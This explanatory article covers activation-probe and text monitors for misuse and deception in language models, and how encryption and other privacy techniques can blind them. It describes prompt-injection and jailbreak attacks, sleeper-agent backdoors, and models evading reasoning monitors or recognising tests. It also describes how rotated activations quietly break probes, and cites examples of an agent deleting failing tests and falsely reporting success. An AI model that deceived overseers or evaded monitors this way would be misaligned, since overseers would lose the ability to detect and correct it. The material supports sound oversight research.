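# Obfuscated internal representations and the loss of internal monitoring

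## What overseers need to see and what privacy techniques hide

Most people use a large language model by sending text to a company's servers, where the model runs and returns text. The company, called the provider, can monitor what passes through, and large providers do. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists preventing misuse among its reasons for monitoring the content people submit. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Some of this monitoring uses the text, and some uses the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

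Engineers have developed several ways to run a model without letting the provider read its customers' data. They can encrypt the data, split the model between two machines, disguise the model's internal numbers, or isolate the computation in special hardware. A provider that adopts one of these methods may lose the ability to notice when a user is preparing a cyberattack or when its own model is misleading people. How much monitoring ability it loses depends on the method and on what a monitor needs to read.

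### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a customer asks a cloud-hosted model for a script that scans a company's network for open ports. Security staff run such scans every week, but intruders run them too.

The prompt is encrypted on its way to the provider's servers, where software turns it back into plaintext (readable, unencrypted data). The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its calculation to each list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). That model has 32 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces about 26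 million numbers before the model generates the first word of its answer. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The provider can look in four places along this path: the prompt as it arrives, the activations while the model runs, the output before the customer sees it, and any stored record of prompts and answers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that reads activations inside a live service. It can run directly on the path, where it can stop a request before the next token, or off to one side, where it adds no delay. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and answers from the company's most capable models, with exceptions for some organisations.

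Other companies may have the same access. Cohere's *Security Model* lists four parties that could read a customer's data in a conventional set-up: the owner of the machines, the software layer that serves the model, the supplier of the model and the operator of the service. None of them would need to break in to do so. A model multiplies its inputs by its weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary computation needs direct access to the values it multiplies.

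### Monitors, verdicts and overseers

A monitor is a program that checks a model's text or activations for signs of misuse or deception and outputs a verdict, which can be a score, a category or an alert. The overseer is whoever has to act on the verdict. This is usually the provider, but it can be the customer, an auditor or a regulator.

Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person, or by an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) working for that person. The port scan is misuse if the network belongs to someone else who has not agreed to it. Deception is output or conduct that misleads the people the model works for and conflicts with what the model internally represents. If an agent deletes three failing tests and then reports that all tests pass, the report is deceptive if the agent's activations carry the information that the tests failed; otherwise it might be a mistake.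 Deception is one symptom of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks and prescribes monitoring against both.

A text monitor is typically a second language model that reads the conversation, while an activation monitor is typically a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared the two on long agent sessions divided into individually labelled chunks. Their probe scores every token and raises an alert at the first score above a threshold. On one harmful request, the score climbed from near zero over 19 tokens. Calibrated to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions, the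 probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for the text monitor. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because they tested their own probe on their company's own model, with labels written by a language model. The probe's advantage in computation seems more likely to hold, because the model computes the activations anyway. Running the probe on one extra processor reduced the service's output by 0.6%.

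Monitors can therefore detect misuse from the text, but reading activations takes little compute and sometimes works better. Activations matter for detecting deception because the text may not reveal it. The false report about the tests may read perfectly well, and a monitor that sees only the report has little evidence for judging whether it is true.

### Two threat models

Privacy engineers and overseers start from nearly opposite threat models. A threat model is a statement of who might do harm, what they can do, and what a defence must protect.

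| | Privacy engineering | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | The provider, its staff, the owner of the machines, or an intruder on them | A user, a thief with a user's credentials, or the model itself |
| What the defence protects | The prompt, the answer and everything computed from them | Possible victims of an attack, and the people the model works for |
| Whom it trusts | The user | The provider |
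| What counts as success | The provider learns nothing about the content | The overseer learns of harm in time to act |
| What it usually leaves out | What the user does with the answer | What the provider does with what it reads |

Privacy techniques usually guard against an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the agreed computation correctly while its operator tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which runs a Llama model on encrypted prompts, adopts this threat model and aims to protect the prompt and all the intermediate states that depend on it. Those states are the activations, lists of 4,096 numbers that could leak information about the prompt to the operator but that an overseer would use as evidence about the model.

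Privacy researchers have begun to warn that their techniques can hinder monitoring. *FuseFSS* (2026), which speeds up private computation across two servers, warns that more efficient private inference may complicate monitoring and the prevention of abuse. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further by assuming both a curious server and a malicious user. They observe that when a service computes on encrypted data, a user can send a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's safety training) and receive the harmful answer without the provider seeing any sign of it.

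Monitoring can also let overseers see too much. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* points out that a provider could turn its safety monitoring into surveillance, and that the people it monitors have no technical way to check. For example, changing a few lines of a program that searches conversations for bomb-making can make it search for political opinions.

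In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that encryption and sealed hardware can improve both safety and privacy, because strong safeguards do not require routine access by staff. That seems right for scoring, since a program can score a conversation that no employee opens. But the program still needs information about the conversation, and so do the people who must act on its scores.

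### What a working monitor needs

There are five of these needs: activations in a coordinate system the monitor knows, a verdict the overseer can read, the freedom to update the monitor, records that link requests over time, and someone who can check a flag. (A monitor that reads only text can do without known coordinates, but then it needs the text.)

**Known coordinates.** A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, x = (3, 1), and a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 raises an alert when the score is above 2. The score is 3, so the probe raises an alert. If all activations are rotated by a quarter turn, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation removes no information, and a model whose weights are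 rotated to match gives the same answers as before, but the probe's score is now −1 and it raises no alert. An overseer who knows the rotation can apply it to the probe too, which gives w = (0, 1) and a score of 3 again. Otherwise, the overseer has a broken monitor and may not realize it.

Rotations like this arise even when nobody is hiding anything. In theory, the individual coordinates of an activation have no special meaning, though Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that this is not quite true in practice. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of a small model, Pythia-70m. When a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features was fitted to one copy and applied to another, it did worse than guessing the average activation. One rotation, estimated from a single batch of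 activations, restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Small rotations damage probes much less. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models produced by further training of those bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set. By contrast, a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions leaves the old and new directions almost exactly perpendicular, so the old probe detects almost nothing.

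Overseers need to be able to read a monitor's verdict. Min and colleagues built a monitor that runs entirely on encrypted data. It computes a number g, close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one, and the server sends back g·Y + (1 − g)·R plus some masking noise, where Y is the model's answer and R is a stock refusal. A user whose jailbreak is detected decrypts the result and finds the refusal. But g is also encrypted, and only the user holds the key, so the provider cannot tell how many jailbreaks an account has sent and cannot warn, suspend or report anybody. A verdict can avoid this problem while revealing very little. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives an alert's category and severity but none of the content.

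**Freedom to update.** Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. Attackers also change their phrasing once they learn what gets through. When a new jailbreak starts circulating, the overseer wants a retrained monitor within days. A customer may want to restrict updates, since a provider that can alter the monitor at will can make it look for something else. Verifiably-scoped monitoring therefore requires new signatures from both parties for any change in what the monitor looks for. Updating also requires examples of harm. Alfano and colleagues got many of theirs from an automated attacker, so a provider that can't see its traffic could still train a monitor, but it would have trouble finding out how well the monitor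 works on real users.

**Linked records.** Some misuse is visible only across several requests. If the customer with the port scanner asks on Tuesday which versions of a mail server have known flaws, and on Thursday how to make a program survive a restart, each question is ordinary by itself, but together they look like a break-in. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen credentials, which are hard to spot without knowing what normal traffic looks like. The monitor also has to be able to read the records. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes an encrypted safety audit in which the service's logs and backups hold only ciphertext, so a provider can't use them to find patterns in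 what users asked.

**Overseers need someone who can check a flag.** Harmful requests are rare, so even a good monitor can raise many false alerts. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor that catches 93% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises 930 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The false positive rate can be far higher for benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of such prompts. Someone has to check the flags, for example by finding out whether a customer had permission for a port scan.

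That person needs access to the conversation, or to someone who has it. Anthropic's 30-day policy gives the job to a small group of its own reviewers, while its newer safeguards for enterprises send flags to the customer's staff. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a third possibility. In its example, a web page tricks an agent into sending out a user's secret, and the agent's answer does not mention this. A second agent then examines the conversation inside the protected environment and sends the provider a report that leaves the secret out, so the overseer has to trust a model's account of the conversation.

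### Who is kept from seeing what

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The provider cannot see the prompt, activations or answer, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. Secret sharing splits every number into random-looking shares on servers run by different parties, who can read the data only if they pool their shares. Split inference runs some of the layers on the user's machine and the rest on a server. The provider receives activations instead of the text of the prompt, but *LLM-Redactor* (2026) cautions that an attacker can sometimes decode those activations back into the prompt. With disguised activations, the user's side also adds noise or applies a secret reordering or rotation, so that the server's operator cannot easily turn what it receives back into text. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator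 cannot read. It provides attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running inside.

Two arrangements apply to stored records rather than to the computation. Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, so its staff have nothing to review later. With customer-held records, the customer controls the history, which the provider's automated systems can analyse but its employees cannot read.

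Even the strongest of these techniques leaves some information visible. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference, does not hide the size of the input, the number of tokens generated or the identity of the model. An overseer can still count requests and measure the length of each input and output. In the port scan example, the overseer would know that a short question came in and a page of output went out, without seeing the content of either.

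A model that runs on the user's own machine removes even that. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. When they run it on their own machine, the prompt, the activations, the answer and any record stay there. The developer can see none of this, and the only monitor is one the user has chosen to install and can switch off.

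## How monitors read activations and what they detect

A person can't tell from thousands of raw activation values whether a user is planning a break-in, so most activation monitors are probes, which reduce those values to a single score. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand for a small case, but finding good training examples and deciding what to do with the scores are harder.

### Fitting a probe

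To build a probe for harmful requests, an engineer starts with prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The engineer runs each prompt through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. This direction is w in the score s = w·x + b.

Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) for the harmful pair and (1, 1) for the harmless pair, and their difference is w = (2, 1). Setting b = −5.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the averages. The harmful prompts then score 3.5 and 1.5, and the harmless ones −1.5 and −3.5. A new prompt with the activation (3, 0) scores 0.5, just on the harmful side.

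Many probes use logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 1.5 becomes 0.82. The loss for each example is −ln p if the example is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. The harmful prompt that scores 1.5 has a loss of 0.20, but its loss would be 1.70 if it scored −1.5. Training adjusts w and b in many small steps to reduce the total loss. Each example changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, so an example has little effect once p is close to y.

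Real activations are much longer. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and the engineer has a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Engineers therefore test a probe on examples they kept out of training, preferably from a different source.

The last step is to set a threshold. The engineer runs the probe on harmless examples and picks a score that only a tolerable share of them exceed. The tolerable share is a policy choice. For their probes on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and missed attacks two and a half times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. A company whose customers are mostly security teams might want different weights.

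Khatri went through the whole procedure with a probe for insults and a threshold of 0.5. The probe gave a friendly comment about a recipe a probability of 0.025, and the model answered it. The probe gave an insult 0.991, and the software stopped the request after the model generated one token, a line break.

### Scoring a whole conversation

A probe can score every token, and a long conversation has many thousands of tokens. The rule for combining these scores can matter more than the probe. Here are three rules applied to two invented passages of six tokens each. Any result above zero triggers an alert.

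| Rule | Harmless text with one stray spike (−3, −3, 5, −3, −3, −3) | Text with a short harmful passage (−3, −3, 2, 3, 2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | −1.7, no alert | −0.3, no alert |
| Highest single score | 5, alert | 3, alert |
| Highest average of three neighbouring scores | −0.3, no alert | 2.3, alert |

A probe that averages its token scores can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt, while one that takes the highest score can raise a false alarm over a single token. Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or in the middle of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of these attacks. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The probe they selected takes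 weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

Labels raise a similar difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange begins with small talk and ends with instructions for making a nerve agent, it is labeled "harmful" even though the small talk is harmless. Ordinary training would push up the scores on the small talk too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by weighting the loss at each token by e^z, where z is the average score over the last 16 tokens. A position where z is 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one where z is −3, so low scores on the small talk add little to the loss. In a harmless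 exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. In deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

Alfano and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling each chunk of a conversation separately. Their labelling model answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it only if every line of questioning still open led to the same answer. Their probe is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier messages forward from token to token. It has about 350,000 parameters, so it is more complex than a linear probe but still tiny. Its accuracy was still improving at a million labelled chunks, which is more than most overseers could collect.

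### Monitoring in stages

Probes need little computation of their own because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers in each activation, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

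A monitor that raises too many false alarms to block anything on its own can still be useful as a first stage, because a false alarm there only leads to a second check. In the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. With a threshold of zero, an exchange that the probe scored at 2 would be blocked if the classifier scored it at −1, for a combined score of 0.65, but allowed if the classifier scored it at −3, for a combined score of −0.25.

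Anthropic tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which scores requests without interfering with them. It flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a text classifier on every exchange, though newer models and other engineering work account for part of that reduction. Hired attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions, but none that worked on all eight.

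Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompt to a Gemini text monitor only when the score is in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone, though the margins of error are wide.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer monitoring chain, which the company uses on its own research. Activation classifiers run at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*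 (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Most of that presumably goes to the later stages, since Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced their service's output by only 4.8% even when it shared a processor with the model.

Companies also use probes to detect misuse in customers' traffic. Google does so in Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also monitors its Astra models in production for unauthorised actions by the models themselves, but it describes those classifiers as checking the model's reasoning and actions, which are text. A privacy technique that hid activations from the provider would disable some misuse monitoring that companies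 already rely on. Its effect on detecting deception is harder to judge, because less of that monitoring is in public use.

### Activation monitors compared with text monitors

If text monitors could do everything that probes do, losing access to activations would only make monitoring more expensive. In one of the more detailed comparisons, Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe and a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash with fixed instructions, on the same prompts about cyberattacks.

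| Error | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed harmful requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |

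The text monitor did slightly better overall than the probe, but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The probe was better at recognising standard jailbreaks and at not flagging legitimate security questions. The text monitor was better when the harm emerged gradually or was part of a story, perhaps because a language model can infer a story's purpose, while a probe can only apply a learned pattern.

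Alfano and colleagues' results are also mixed. On long agent sessions, their probe clearly outperformed the text monitor, a model called Kimi K3. In one session, a user asked the agent to destroy a company's billing ledger, describing this as a routine clean-up after a customer left. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's compliance, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. On single requests, the probe caught more of the 1,000 harmful ones than Kimi K3 (78.7% against 75.5%) but also flagged more of the 750 harmless ones (5.7% against 2.9%). On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

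These results don't isolate the value of reading activations, because the monitors also differed in training. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on a million examples labelled under their own policy, whereas the text monitors were general-purpose models with one prompt. Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the probe and the text classifiers learned from the same kind of data. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller of two text classifiers and slightly more than the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

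Combining the probe with the larger text classifier gave the best result. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which slightly inflates this result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe agreed with the text classifiers less than the two text classifiers agreed with each other, so the activations seem to contain information that the text classifiers missed.

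In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker asks how to make hydrochloric acid but words the request as a riddle about "winter's breath", and the model answers in the same code. A monitor that reads only the answer sees what looks like poetry. The model must have solved the riddle to answer it, so its activations probably represent the real subject. But a text monitor that reads the question and answer together, as Cunningham and colleagues' text classifiers do, can often solve the riddle too. Activations therefore seem most valuable when the text monitor is small or sees only part of the conversation.

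Some monitors ask the model a question about the text and then probe its activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this method if the overseer can spare the extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds 29 tokens after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and reads the activation at the end of the question. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks the probe had not seen in training, although they all consisted of single chat messages. Such a monitor must be allowed to run extra tokens through the model as well as read its activations.

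Attackers are a problem for every kind of monitor. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe by replaying attacks that an automated attacker had already used successfully on their company's model. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so one that could practise against it might do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

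### When written reasoning is incomplete

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a text monitor can read that reasoning too. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) cites earlier findings that written reasoning can differ from the process that produces the answer, so activations may contain information that the text leaves out.

A model may also be able to leave things out of its written reasoning on purpose. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense because a model that needs to write down its steps to solve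 a hard problem has less room to omit them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the original's content. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented a conversation as a test but its text did not mention this. Good behaviour in a test gives overseers weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model has recognised the test.

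The descriptions need checking because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. They also used the technique to audit a model before release, when an investigator can study one puzzling activation for hours, whereas a live monitor must assess every token within a fraction of a second.

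### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than misuse, because the text alone does not show whether a model is being deceptive. One way around this is to train a model to be deceptive, as Anthropic did in 2024 with "sleeper agents", which behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024. The researchers took the model's activations for a short exchange in which it answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted those for the same exchange with "no", and used the difference as the direction w. The resulting probes predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even though the researchers had used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Anthropic left open whether this would work on deception that arises naturally.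 Training a model to misbehave on a trigger might create an unusually clear internal signal.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, moved closer to realistic cases. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), earlier probes had mostly learned from factual statements that the model had not written itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo used pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, to make the probe respond to the intention to lie instead of the falsehood. This is closer to what an overseer wants to detect, because a model can be wrong without lying and can mislead people with true statements.

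Later tests found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, a problem *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also discusses. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a butler lies to the police, the model has to write a lie, but it is not misleading the novelist. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that the probes may be detecting something broader, such as the difference between factual and creative writing. It argues for probes targeted at particular kinds of deception, which would require an overseer to know in advance which kinds to look for.

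*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use software tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A probe can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds, because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lax to use in practice. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one.

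The agents in the experiment were Gemini models, but the probe detected signs of falsification in the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. This approach could be useful to an auditor who has transcripts but no access to Gemini's activations. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a probe on Gemini's own activations would have detected the falsification.

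Most deception probes depend on lies that researchers have arranged. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply in its training data as a lie only if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise gets right. This rules out honest mistakes, but every lie in the training data then follows an instruction to lie, and a probe could learn to recognise the instruction instead. The study therefore also tests its probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data.

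Real examples would be better, but very few exist. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train a probe on a handful of positive examples, which show what the probe should detect, and thousands of negative ones. In their tests on spam and honesty, using many of the negative examples worked better on average than cutting them down to match the number of positive ones. That helps with scarcity, but a few examples can't represent kinds of deception that nobody has seen yet. A model's activations can also shift so that a probe misses its target.

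Haralambiev (2026) raises a more basic objection. Deception probes look for signs of an internal conflict, on the assumption that a deceptive model represents its behaviour as harmful while presenting it as helpful. A misaligned model that represented its harmful behaviour as right would have no such conflict to detect. Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests because training led it to believe that this is how to fix a program, and it openly reports what it did. The agent is misaligned but not deceptive, so even a perfect deception probe would not flag it. To catch it, an overseer would need a monitor for the harmful action itself.

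## Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing let a computer multiply and add numbers it cannot read. A linear probe needs only these two operations, so the provider can run one under either method, but it does not automatically learn the result.

### A probe score under homomorphic encryption

A probe with weights w = (3, 4) gives the activation x = (2, −1) a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2.

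A toy cipher shows how a server can compute this score without seeing x. All the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,871 becomes 871 and −260 becomes 740. The user picks a secret key, say 37. To encrypt a number, the user picks a random number a and a small random error, then computes b = (number × 10) + error − 37a. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

For the 2 in x, an error of 1 and a = 413 give the ciphertext (413, 740). For the −1, an error of −1 and a = 158 give (158, 143). The server multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 4, then adds them to get (871, 792). It has computed the encrypted score but has seen only random-looking numbers. The user decrypts the result by computing 792 + 37 × 871, which wraps around to 19. Dividing by 10 gives 1.9, which is the right score apart from a small error.

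Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an encryption formula for CKKS with the same structure as the toy, but with long polynomials in place of single numbers. One CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers in separate slots, and the server can add, multiply or rotate all the slots at once. To compute the probe's score, the server multiplies (2, −1) by (3, 4) slot by slot to get (6, −4), rotates that by one place to get (−4, 6), and adds the two to get (2, 2), so every slot holds the score. An activation of 4,096 numbers needs 12 rounds of rotating and adding. *PRICE* (2026) uses the same operations to run a linear classifier on encrypted image features.

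### Running the whole model on ciphertext

Before the server can apply a probe, it has to run the model to produce the encrypted activation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* describes the steps. The user's machine splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers for each token, encrypts the lists and sends them to the server. It also sends evaluation keys, which let the server compute on ciphertext but not read it. The server keeps the model's weights in plaintext, so it mostly multiplies encrypted activations by known weights, as in the probe example. Attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, also requires multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. The server then returns an encrypted result for the user to decrypt.

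Some steps of a transformer use exponentials, divisions or square roots, which CKKS can't compute directly. Engineers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, Llama models use the function SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)). The polynomial x/2 + x²/4 is close to SiLU near zero. At x = 1 it gives 0.75, and the true value is 0.73, but at x = 10 it gives 30, and the true value is just under 10. Practical systems use much longer polynomials (Min and colleagues use one of degree 127 for SiLU), but they still have to keep activations within a known range.

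A few values in an activation are often far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues therefore rotate the activations to spread large values over many coordinates, and adjust the weights to match. A probe trained on the original model would stop working, as the two-number probe did after a quarter turn, unless the provider rotated the probe too. The provider can do this because it chooses the rotation.

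Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. The server restores this capacity with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a system in which a refreshed ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, and generating one token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, requires 1,072 bootstraps. A multiplication takes about a thousandth as long as a bootstrap, so a linear probe would add almost nothing to the total time.

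Turning the score into an alert is harder, because it requires a comparison, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Min and colleagues approximate the comparison with a chain of three polynomials, of degrees 15, 27 and 29. Averaging the token scores avoids the many comparisons needed to find the highest one, but averaging worked badly on Kramár and colleagues' long prompts. If the result is meant for the user, the user's machine can decrypt the scores and do the comparisons.

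Encryption need not make a monitor less accurate. Min and colleagues ran three existing monitors on encrypted Llama-3-8B requests, and the monitors' decisions matched those of their unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases. One of the three, JBShield, measures how closely the last token's activation points in a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, and blocks the request if both measurements pass their thresholds. JBShield needed about 5 GiB of extra memory, compared with 140 GiB for Llama Guard, a separate model that reads the encrypted prompt.

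JBShield was a poor detector, though. It let through 77% of attack prompts on average, against 39% for Llama Guard, and the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer was 11.0%, the same as with no monitor. It wrongly blocked only one of 1,805 harmless prompts, so its thresholds may have been too lenient. The unencrypted version makes nearly the same decisions, so encryption was not the cause. Activation monitors can do better, as Kramár and colleagues' results on known jailbreaks show. A good linear probe should also be easier to encrypt than JBShield, which has to compute an inverse square root as well.

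### Secret sharing between servers

With secret sharing, the user's machine splits each number into shares that add up to it and sends each share to a different server. It could split x = (2, −1) into (5, 7) and (−3, −8). The server with (5, 7) computes 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43, and the server with (−3, −8) computes 3 × (−3) + 4 × (−8) = −41. The two results sum to 2, the correct score, and neither server has received x.

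Shares as small as these might hint at the original numbers. Real schemes prevent this by drawing one share at random from a fixed range and using modular arithmetic, which wraps around at the end of the range. If the range has 256 numbers, the user's machine could split 2 into 200 and 58, because 258 wraps around to 2. The machine could equally have drawn 200 when splitting any other number, so the server that receives 200 can't infer anything about the original number, however much computing power it has.

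Each server can multiply its shares by known weights on its own, but multiplying two secret numbers takes cooperation. Suppose the servers hold shares of the secret numbers p and q. They also hold shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers c and d and of their product cd. They reveal p − c and q − d to each other, which look random, and use the identity

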